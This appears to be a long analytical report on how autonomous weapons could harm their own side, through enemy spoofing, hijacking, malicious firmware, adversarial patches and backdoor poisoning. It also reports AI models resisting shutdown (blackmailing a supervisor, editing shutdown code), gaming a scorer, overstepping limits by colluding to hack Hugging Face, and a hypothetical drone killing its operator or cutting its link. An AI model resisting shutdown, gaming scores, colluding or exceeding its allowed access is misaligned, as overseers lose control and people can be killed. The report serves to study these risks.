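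The incidents continued in May, when a drone crashed near a Latvian oil storage site. The crash set off a political crisis that the Kyiv Independent links to the fall of the prime minister. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter jet shot down a probably Ukrainian drone over Estonia during heavy Russian jamming and spoofing (Estonian Defence Forces, *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November.

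Strays are a small share of the drones Ukraine launches. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO*, a Polish report, gives a Finnish military estimate of about 2,500 Ukrainian drones in one week of late March. According to UNIAN's summary of a later article in The Times, about ten had strayed since March, with no casualties. Even if all ten came from that one week, they would be only 0.4 percent of the total, although others may have crashed unnoticed.

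Nobody has shown publicly that Russia chose where these drones went. Ukraine says it has intelligence that Russia diverts them deliberately, and Latvia has officially blamed "Russian electronic warfare action" for one intrusion, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there*. But jamming meant only to protect the ports could have the same effect, because the ports are close to the border and small navigation errors add up on flights of up to 1,000 kilometres. Russia has a motive, since it benefits from the trouble this causes between Ukraine and its allies, but that doesn't prove intent.

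### Why diversion is more dangerous for an autonomous weapon

The Shaheds and the Ukrainian long-range drones in these cases were mostly flying to coordinates a person had chosen, so they were not autonomous weapons under the main definitions. When such a drone goes off course, it hits whatever is where it comes down. If its explosion is dangerous within 20 metres and there are two groups of soldiers per square kilometre, a drone that comes down at random has about a 1 in 400 chance of landing dangerously close to one of them.

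A drone that searches for its own targets is much more dangerous when it strays than one sent to fixed coordinates. As an illustration, if its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide and there are two groups of soldiers per square kilometre, it will pass over about four groups in ten kilometres, and it may attack the first one its software recognises as soldiers. An enemy might therefore not need precise control over the drone. Shifting its calculated position by a few kilometres could make it start searching on its owners' side of the front.

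Crews that rely on a map boundary to protect their own troops would be especially vulnerable, because the software checks the boundary against the same false position. This is probably the easiest way for an enemy to turn an offensive autonomous weapon against its owners, though there is no public report of it happening.

Drones that navigate by camera, such as Russia's V2U, avoid the problem as long as they don't use satellite signals. Some use both, and a developer told IEEE Spectrum that his company's drone can fly through a jammed area until it regains satellite navigation. False signals could then mislead it, unless its software compares the satellite position with what the camera shows.

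### Taking over the controls

To hijack a drone through its radio link, an enemy has to send commands that the drone accepts in place of the pilot's. If the link uses strong encryption and checks where each command comes from, the enemy also needs the secret key. Watching the drone's video is much easier because the enemy only has to receive a signal, which is often unencrypted. In 2009, Iraqi insurgents used cheap commercial software to watch video from American Predator drones, but they could not steer the drones.

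News.ru, a Russian outlet, reports a slightly stronger claim. Alexander Sladkov, a war correspondent attached to a Russian volunteer corps, said he had watched a soldier break into the control system of an approaching Ukrainian drone. His account is not good evidence of a hijacking, because he described the soldier seeing through the drone's camera, not flying it, and he was praising his own side's technology.

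An enemy can also use the link to find the crew. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Military Eliminate Russian Molniya Drone Operators Using New Tactic, Video* reports a Ukrainian unit's claim that it used a weakness in Russia's Molniya drones to locate their operators, then attacked them with its own drones. If that is true, the Molniyas' signals helped the unit kill their operators without taking control of the drones.

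### Malicious code

An enemy who can change a drone's software before launch doesn't need to defeat its radio link. The closest public case is the July 2025 breach of servers belonging to Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group. The group makes "1001", replacement software that removes flight limits from commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI. More than 400 service centres install it using laptops that the group's servers update.

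The intruders displayed a false message on the laptops and switched the servers off. Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that the group behind the software then checked the preceding week's software and found no changes. The Record reports in *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* that the group called the risk of hidden code "extremely low". The group had an interest in reassuring its users, but there is no public sign that any drone misbehaved.

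The breach therefore only disrupted supply. Shakirov estimates that it delayed the conversion of 500 to 560 drones a day, based on the group's unverifiable claim to have converted 250,000. At that rate, a malicious update that went unnoticed for a month could have reached about 17,000 drones.

To turn those drones against Russian troops, the intruders would have needed code that went unnoticed, waited for the right moment and directed each drone to a friendly target. Code that shuts a drone down is simpler and more likely to work. The hackers who attacked the Russian drone maker Gaskar later that month also claimed to have stopped production, but did not claim to have altered any drones. The Record could not verify their claim.

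An enemy could also hide malicious code in drones that might be captured and reused. Russian soldiers who reprogram captured Ukrainian drones have complained of finding such code, according to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*. It supposedly damages computers, reveals the new operator's location or lets someone else take control of the drone. If a Ukrainian crew used the code to regain control, the drone could attack the people flying it. But Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* traces the claims to a video that appears to come from Russian sources, and no attack of this kind is on record. An army can avoid the risk by not reusing captured drones.

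### Deceiving the camera

An enemy can also try to deceive recognition software. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns against software that finds cars in aerial pictures. They calculated patterns that would lower the software's "objectness" score, its confidence that a picture contains any object. Then they printed the patterns and photographed them with real cars.

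In simulation, strips around the car worked best, cutting the score by about 86 percent. Outdoors, a pattern of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better, cutting the score by 66 to 80 percent. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably improve them.

This is good evidence that such patterns can work outside a computer, but the conditions favoured the attackers. They had complete knowledge of the software, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) warns that camouflage designed in simulation may not work well on real vehicles, and that object detectors generally withstand tiny changes to an image better than simpler classifiers do.

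Woo and Lee were also trying to hide cars, which protects an enemy's vehicles without making a drone attack anyone else. Hiding them could still raise the share of attacks made on friendly vehicles. In the earlier illustration, a group of drones correctly attacked 900 enemy vehicles and made an average of 0.2 attacks on friendly ones. If patterns hid nine-tenths of the enemy vehicles, the share of attacks made on friendly vehicles would rise from about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 450. The number of those attacks would stay the same unless the drones searched longer because they had found fewer targets, and so came across more friendly vehicles.

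To make a drone attack its owners directly, the enemy would have to make its software label something harmless as a target. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) describes a laboratory example in which markings on a model turtle made software classify it as a rifle. On a battlefield, the enemy would have to get such markings onto the owners' vehicles without anyone noticing. Placing a decoy near the owners' troops or a village is more practical, because the drone would only have to miss slightly for its explosion to hurt them.

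### Poisoned training data

An enemy might instead tamper with the images the software learns from. In a "backdoor" attack, someone adds a small pattern to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The software learns to associate the pattern with the false label but otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Later, someone displays the pattern in front of the weapon's camera to trigger the false label.

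Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested a data-poisoning attack at the Dutch research organisation TNO, using pictures of military and civilian vehicles. The attack worked only after they had poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they doubt it would be practical. They also found that existing methods for detecting poisoned images were inadequate and built a better one. They worked in a laboratory with few images, so their results are weak evidence about a large military system.

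It is harder for an enemy to poison a drone's training data when the maker uses its own combat footage, because the enemy can change how its vehicles are painted but not how the maker labels them. Makers who download public images or pretrained models take a bigger risk, because an outsider may have altered them.

### What a captured drone reveals

Some drones fail to explode, and an enemy can study their computers, as Ukrainian investigators did with the unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia.

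Captors who can read the module can learn which objects the drone attacks, and may learn how confident the software has to be before it attacks. The stored terrain images show where the drone was meant to fly, which helps in planning defences and decoys. If the module also contains radio keys that other drones share, the captors might be able to send those drones commands.

The recognition software may be the most valuable part of a captured drone, because the enemy can run it on their own computers and try thousands of patterns without waiting for another drone. They would then have the complete knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed. Eckersley notes that attackers can also fool software they cannot inspect, but it takes more work. Because copies of a drone usually share the same flaws, a pattern that fools the captured one will probably fool the others until their makers update them.

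By reading the software, captors can learn how to hide from the whole fleet, but that doesn't let them reprogram the other drones. Encryption makes both reading and reprogramming harder, but a drone has to decrypt its software to run it, so captors with enough time and skill may still be able to read it.

### With or without a link

An army can protect a drone from hijacking by removing its radio link. The army can then no longer call the drone back, and the drone depends entirely on its sensors and stored instructions.

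| Guidance | Can jamming cut off the crew? | Can false satellite signals divert it? | Can the crew call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a radio link | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, while the link works |
| Pilot with a fibre-optic cable | No | Rarely | Yes, until the cable breaks |
| Preset coordinates, no link | There is no link to cut | Yes, if it uses satellites | No |
| Finds its own targets by camera, no link | There is no link to cut | No, if it also navigates by camera | No |

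Fibre-optic drones avoid part of the trade-off because they send signals through a cable instead of by radio. Euromaidan Press describes them as impervious to electronic warfare. The pilot can still see the target and turn the drone away. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and one pilot can't fly a hundred of them at once.

Another compromise is a link that accepts only a command to abort. An enemy who broke into it could stop the drones but couldn't give them new targets, so at worst the army would lose the attack. Jamming could still block the command, and an army that fears losing a whole attack to one stolen key may prefer no link at all.

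A compromised weapon is also harder to notice when it has no link, and its owners might find out only from the troops under attack. Eckersley warns that people far from a system may take longer to realise that an enemy controls it, and that whoever can take over one drone may be able to take over every copy. Scharre lists hacking and enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of mass fratricide.

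### How likely is deliberate turning?

An enemy is far more likely to divert a weapon than to make it attack its owners. The Hajun Project recorded 248 Russian drones entering Belarus in five months of 2024, and there is no public evidence that any struck Russian or Belarusian forces. If none did, the rule of three puts the chance of such a strike below about 1.2 percent per diversion. That bound is rough, because the drones often flew in groups and Belarus suppresses news of crashes. In October 2024, the authorities detained a homeowner after a camera filmed one crash.

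An enemy that could break into a drone would often do better to disable it than to turn it on its owners. Disabling it is easier and immediately protects the enemy's own troops, whereas an attempt to redirect a live warhead may fail and reveal the break-in. An enemy with secret access to a large fleet might instead save that access for a decisive battle. The lack of past cases is therefore weaker evidence against one large, carefully prepared attack than against frequent small ones.

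Using a captured drone against its former owners is easier than taking control of one in flight. Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia may be collecting Ukrainian drones to attack a NATO country and blame Ukraine, according to UNIAN's summary of The Times. But Russia would launch those drones itself, so this would not be a case of a weapon turning in flight.

If armies use many autonomous weapons near their own troops and those weapons rely on satellite navigation, some will probably attack their own side by 2030 after interference sends them to the wrong place. An enemy is much less likely to take over a whole fleet and direct it against its owners. To do that, the enemy would need access to software that many drones share and code that testing doesn't catch, and the owners would have to be unable to stop the drones once the attack begins.

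## Could a weapon attack its operators in pursuit of its own goal?

A weapon might also attack its operators without enemy involvement, because its training rewarded it for doing so. The best-known example is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a drone was learning in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each attack. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so when the operator sometimes said no, it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone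 then started destroying the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

None of this happened. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). But he also said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

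Uncorrected versions from the Belarusian broadcaster CTV.by and Mexico's TV Azteca (*Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano*) are still online, and both present the story as a real test. Nobody ran the experiment, so the story is not evidence that AI drones attack their operators. It is still worth studying as an argument, because the reasoning is mostly sound.

### Why attacking the operator could pay

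Suppose a designer trains a drone in a simulator and gives it 10 points for each missile site it destroys. Each mission has 20 sites, and the simulated operator vetoes 30 percent of the attacks. A drone that obeys the vetoes destroys 14 sites and scores 140 points, while one that kills the operator at the start, and can still fire, destroys all 20 and scores 200.

The designer notices this and adds a 100-point penalty for killing the operator. That option now earns 100 points, which is worse than obeying. But cutting the radio link also ends the vetoes, and it still earns 200 because it carries no penalty.

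A penalty for killing the operator that is large enough for one mission can also be too small for another. If there are n targets worth v points each, and the operator vetoes a fraction q of them, killing the operator scores more than obeying whenever the penalty is less than q × n × v. Here that is 60 points, so a penalty of 100 is enough. In a mission with 40 sites, the same penalty is too small, because the weapon scores 280 points by obeying and 400 − 100 = 300 by killing the operator.

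A better rule would award points only for targets that the operator has approved.

| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Cut the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for every site destroyed | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, with a penalty of 100 for killing the operator | 140 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 points for each approved site destroyed | 140 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule exposes a gap in Hamilton's story. In the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of his talk, which Willison (2023) quotes, the human gives the "final go/no go". If the drone could not fire without a "go", killing the operator would have left it unable to attack anything, so the story makes sense only if the drone could fire when it got no answer.

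Even under the better rule, if the drone's software chooses which pictures to send to the operator, it could earn 200 points by sending pictures that make every site look like a valid target. Nobody at the control station would die, but the operator would have little basis for vetoing a strike.

Researchers call this kind of fault specification gaming, meaning that a trained system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Many examples have occurred in harmless settings. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing video game for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

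Software can learn such a trick by trial and error without understanding it. If random variation leads the drone to hit the radio tower in one of every 1,000 simulated missions, a million missions would contain about 1,000 cases in which hitting the tower led to a higher score, and training would make the behaviour more common. The drone can learn this only if the simulator includes a tower it can hit and an operator whose vetoes stop when the tower falls. Training in a simulator that contains only a drone and missile sites can't produce attacks on the operator or reveal whether the drone would carry them out.

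The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and its choices meet six conditions, it will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed. Most of the conditions require only that its preferences be consistent. The most important here is that its preferences depend on what happens afterwards and not on whether it has tampered with the button. The 100-point penalty for killing the operator removes this condition for that kind of tampering, but the condition still holds for cutting the link.

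Thorstad thinks people infer too much from such results. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. So an agent's preference for finishing a task doesn't determine what it does when someone tells it to stop. This is a fair point, and a rule that awards points only for approved targets gives a drone something like the dog's preferences. But a designer has to think of that rule, and "10 points per target" is more obvious.

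### What a real weapon would need

For Hamilton's story to come true outside a simulator, a weapon would need:

- an objective that its makers had trained over whole missions, so that a veto costs it something;
- some internal model of the operator's role, even if only a learned association between a certain building and interrupted attacks;
- the ability to plan, or at least to carry out a learned sequence in which it deals with the operator before the targets;
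- actions that reach the operator, such as a weapon within range of the control station or access to the software that handles orders.

Most attack drones meet almost none of these conditions. Their makers train the recognition software to match labels to pictures, one picture at a time. The training doesn't reward the software for destroying a truck, and once training ends there is usually no score at all for an operator's veto to lower. Fixed guidance code then steers the drone to whatever the software has picked out.

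A single-use drone would also earn nothing by diving on its operator, because it would have no warhead left for the targets. This changes if many drones share one score. In a group of 20 single-use drones with 20 targets, one drone could destroy the control station and the other 19 could each hit a target, for 190 points instead of 140. A swarm trained for a shared score is therefore a more plausible candidate for attacking its operators than a single-use drone scored on its own.

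The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so nobody could veto its attack after launch. Even a far more capable program would have had no reason to attack an operator to prevent a veto. No public account of the drone's software describes anything like a mission-wide score.

A Swedish test in January 2026 went slightly further. Software from the company Scaleout found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by with a working link to the drone, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Ranking targets is a kind of choice, but software can do it without any model of the pilot's role.

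Ukraine already uses small swarms in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes software from the company Swarmer that typically controls one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. A person sets the target and orders the strike. The drones then decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining munitions. The operator can abort the mission but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, which makes it harder to stop in time. However, the swarm's choices concern the order of attack, and nothing in the description suggests that it has learned to treat the operator as an obstacle.

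The closest military match is a program that learns to fly a fighter by trial and error. In 2020, such a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated one-on-one dogfights, in a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Similar programs have since flown a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. These programs learn from the outcome of a whole fight, so they meet one of the requirements. But the contest had no operator who could veto a shot, so the program could not have learned to get around a veto.

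### AI agents that resisted shutdown

The best evidence that a capable system might work around its operators comes from language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text and then on tasks. A model is called an agent when it is connected to tools that let it run commands and act on the results over many steps. Unlike an image recogniser, an agent can plan and describe its operator's role in detail.

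In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is fairly close to Hamilton's story, since the model used the means available to act against the person who was about to stop it. But the researchers had supplied both the shutdown threat and the material for blackmail, so we can't infer from the result how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

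Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a broader test on thirteen models. They gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 2 percent of trials for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of trials when told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Thorstad objects that this is one study of one harmless task and that most of the resistance comes from one model. The second objection is accurate for the trials with clearer instructions, but three models resisted nearly every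 time without them.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team looked into the cause by running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as disobedience, even an attempt to save finished work.

With the original instructions, the model complied with shutdown only 7 percent of the time. A warning that it might be shut down and must allow this raised compliance to 84 percent. When the instructions also gave shutdown priority over the maths, the model complied in all 1,000 trials. It did so even when told that shutdown meant being wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time if the order came after it had finished the problems.

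The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to finish a task under conflicting instructions, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive. That seems right, but Hamilton's drone doesn't need a survival drive either. It attacks its operator because the operator's orders conflict with its task, which is much the same conflict the team found. One commenter on the team's post similarly objected that an AI resisting shutdown so it can finish its work is exactly what people have long worried about.

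Encouragingly, setting clear priorities stopped the resistance in the test. But by the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. At that rate, an army that issued 10,000 stop orders would see about 30 ignored. The DeepMind team also says that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

Palisade Research, the nonprofit that developed the maths test, has run a similar test with a robot dog. Its *Technical Report* describes a language model that controlled the dog through its camera and movement commands, with the task of patrolling a room containing a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After seeing a person press the button, the model prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for instance by changing the relevant code. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown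 made this behaviour less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The experiment is more useful for showing that the behaviour isn't confined to text exercises. The robot also had access to the code that could shut it down, and a weapon's designers could deny it that access.

*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots also protected other models, defying orders and deceiving users who asked them to delete another model. If similar software ran a group of drones, the others might resist an order to shut one down.

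### The Hugging Face incident

All of those results come from tests that researchers designed to provoke disobedience. A much larger, unintended case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. By mistake, some agents had impossible tasks.

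The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

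The agents' motive is the most relevant finding here. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but their written reasoning assumed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. This is specification gaming on a large scale. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and OpenAI's limits were in the way.

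Two details matter for weapons. First, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others, just as one drone in the swarm calculation above gives up its own target so that 19 others can hit theirs. Second, the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and they joined anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack quickly took part. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* singled out one agent that refused after identifying the activity as malicious.

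The evidence is good but incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed more than a thousand full transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an opinion article, Rebecca Gordon follows this incident by asking readers to imagine armed agents escaping the constraints that armies place on them. She then writes that this is already happening in Ukraine and cites the Zaporizhzhia strike. But Russian operators sent that drone towards the city with software meant to pick a target there, so it didn't escape any constraints. A small computer that recognises propane tanks also can't write programs, search the internet or divide up work among hundreds of copies, as the OpenAI agents could.

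### Language models in military planning

Militaries are starting to use the two kinds of software together in headquarters rather than inside drones. In 2025 the Pentagon hired the company Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system in which language-model agents help staff draft and test military plans. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force's plans depend on AI agents, and that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with them.

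A model that only drafts plans can't fire at anyone, because people decide whether to use the plan. But they have less control if they can't check what they approve. In Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 17 hours to read them all. The systems ranked their solutions, so officers would probably look only at the top few, and the ranking would largely determine which one they chose. Collins does not say whether these systems used language models.

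Swarm control would bring a language model closer to the weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, worth up to $100 million, for software that lets commanders direct groups of drones in plain language. A language model is the obvious tool for turning "search the treeline and stop at the road" into instructions for each drone. There is no public evidence that one has chosen targets for a swarm in combat, and Anthropic has refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. Cheap drones also can't carry the largest models, which would have to run at a command post and send instructions by radio, so jamming would cut the drones off from both the model and the commander.

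A model in that position would still come much closer to meeting the requirements than any current drone. Companies already train language models on whole tasks. The model could identify its commander and plan several steps ahead. It would also handle the commander's messages, so it could obstruct an order to stop without firing at anyone. It might delay the order, reword it or falsely report that the drones had received it.

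The percentages from the shutdown tests are weak evidence of how often this would happen. The tests deliberately set a task against a stop order, most of the models in them date from 2025, and armies would train and instruct their models differently. But the same conflict would arise in a swarm, because a commander calls off an attack when the swarm still has a task to finish. The problem of many copies behaving alike, as they did at Hugging Face, would also apply.

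An army could test such a system for the fault before deploying it, by running the same simulated missions with and without vetoes and comparing how often the link failed or orders arrived late. If the link failed in 5 percent of missions without vetoes and 15 percent of those with them, the software might be causing the difference. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, since models sometimes recognise tests. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini disobeyed despite an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

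### Who would get hurt?

No weapon is publicly known to have attacked its operators to improve a score. Nearly all of today's AI-guided drones are recognition-based, and the chance that one of them will do this by 2030 is close to zero because they have no score to improve. The chance is higher for swarms that train for a shared score or take orders through a language model. Armies may field some of these swarms by 2030, but probably only a few at first, and under close watch.

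Even then, a badly designed weapon would more probably evade its operator than attack them. In the calculation, cutting the link earns as many points as killing the operator and carries no penalty. Delaying an order would often be easier still, and training tends to find the easier route first.

A drone that escapes its operator's control could still kill people on its own side. In the example, it goes on to strike the six sites that the operator would have vetoed. Operators often veto attacks because friendly troops or civilians may be at the target, and those people would be in more danger than the operator.

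## Can people stop a weapon that starts to go wrong?

A person can usually stop a weapon that attacks slowly and still has a working radio link. If the attacks come seconds apart, or an enemy jams the link, the only limits on the harm are those built into the weapon before launch.

### Approving or aborting attacks

The strongest safeguard is to require a person's approval for each attack. If a weapon mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, it can't attack unless the person makes the same mistake. Approval does not help against a mechanical fault, such as the broken part that turned a South African gun on its own troops. Approval also takes time. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each target, 100 targets take 50 minutes, so a commander who wants 100 drones to strike together needs 100 operators or much hastier checks.

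A supervisor who can only abort attacks will often be too late to prevent the first few. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 single-use drones are searching for trucks, a shared software flaw makes them classify friendly trucks as hostile, and one drone attacks every four seconds.

| Seconds since the first attack | What happens | Wrong attacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first drone hits a friendly truck | 1 |
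| 5 | The supervisor notices the explosion on the video | 2 |
| 15 | The supervisor realises that the truck was friendly | 4 |
| 23 | The abort command reaches the drones | 6 |

The drone due to strike at 24 seconds is already diving and may be unable to turn away, so the army loses six or seven trucks. If the attacks had been a minute apart, the same supervisor would have stopped the drones after the army had lost one truck.

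Real delays can be much longer. When the *Gettysburg* fired at friendly jets, the officer monitoring the battle let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire. The 20 drones in the example would all have struck within the first 76 seconds. Swarmer's Ukrainian swarm software, which lets an operator transmit only once a minute, would add an average wait of 30 seconds, long enough for the drones in the example to make seven or eight more attacks.

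If the enemy jams the link, the supervisor may not see the first hit, and an abort command won't reach the drone. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. Having it stop would let an enemy defeat the attack with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can correct a mistake. Armies want autonomous drones largely because of jamming, so many will choose to let them carry on.

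### Limits built into the weapon

Limits on area and time don't depend on a communications link. They reduce the number of people a faulty weapon can encounter, and a drone that searches for ten minutes will pass over roughly half as many vehicles as one that searches for twenty. A map boundary fails if false satellite signals give the drone the wrong position. A timer is harder to interfere with. In still air, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and shuts down after 12 minutes can't travel more than 20 kilometres from its launch point, whatever position its software calculates. That may still be far enough to reach friendly troops, and neither limit protects a friendly unit or a family car that enters the area after launch.

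A minimum arming distance keeps the warhead from exploding until the weapon has travelled that far, so a drone that crashes on take-off doesn't kill the people who launched it. A common American 40 mm grenade arms after about 14 to 27 metres. This doesn't help if the weapon arms and then circles back, as the torpedo that sank the *Tang* did. Navies later fitted torpedoes with devices that shut them down if they turn back towards the submarine that fired them. A drone could have a similar rule, but it would rely on the drone's own estimate of its heading and position.

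Self-destruction deals with weapons that have found no target. A timer destroys or disarms the weapon so that it can't kill somebody who walks past a week later, and this may also keep an enemy from studying the software. But the timer can't stop a wrong attack before it runs out, the explosion can hurt people underneath, and some of the mechanisms fail. A 1996 protocol on mines allows up to 10 percent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a backup, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

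Of these safeguards, only recognising friendly forces deals directly with mistaken identity. An army could put radio beacons on its trucks and program its drones never to attack a vehicle with a valid signal. In the earlier illustration, a group of drones made an average of 0.2 attacks on friendly vehicles. If 95 percent of those vehicles had working beacons, the average would fall to 0.01. But the enemy could use the signals to find the trucks, or protect its own vehicles with captured beacons. Beacons on military vehicles also would not protect civilians.

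Testing can help people fix a fault before anyone gets hurt, but only if the tests include the conditions that trigger it. Armies also rarely have time to run the 30,000 test encounters needed to support a claim that a weapon makes only 1 error in 10,000.

Using several safeguards together is less effective than it looks, because they often fail at the same time. Suppose the abort command, a satellite-based boundary and live updates on the positions of friendly units would each stop 90 percent of wrong attacks. If they failed independently, only 1 wrong attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But a jammer can disable all three at once. If that happened on one mission in 20, about 5 percent of wrong attacks would get through, about 50 times as many. A timer or an arming distance would still work during jamming.

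### When people trust the machine too much

A working link is also not enough if the person approves whatever the machine recommends. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

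In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how people respond when a computer aid misses a problem or gives a wrong prompt. They had 80 students do a simulated flying task that involved watching gauges. Half also had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them that the aid was not perfect but that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

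In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published experiments that more closely resembled a decision about using a weapon. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each marked as enemy or ally. They then had to remember how one picture had been marked, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

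None of these people were trained operators, and Holbrook's task tested a hazy memory, which makes deferring more reasonable. The exact percentages don't apply to soldiers. But people also rely too much on machines when their own lives are at stake. The US road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes that reportedly involved Tesla's Autopilot, which requires drivers to keep watching the road. According to Kahn and colleagues, the regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

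Knowledge of AI seems to help people judge when to trust it, but a little knowledge may lead them to trust it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with slightly more relied on it too much, and those with the most were more balanced. A short course that only introduces operators to a weapon's software might therefore make them more likely to rely on it too much.

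### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compared how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis. The comparison is useful because the two systems can do much the same things, and both have semi-automatic and automatic modes.

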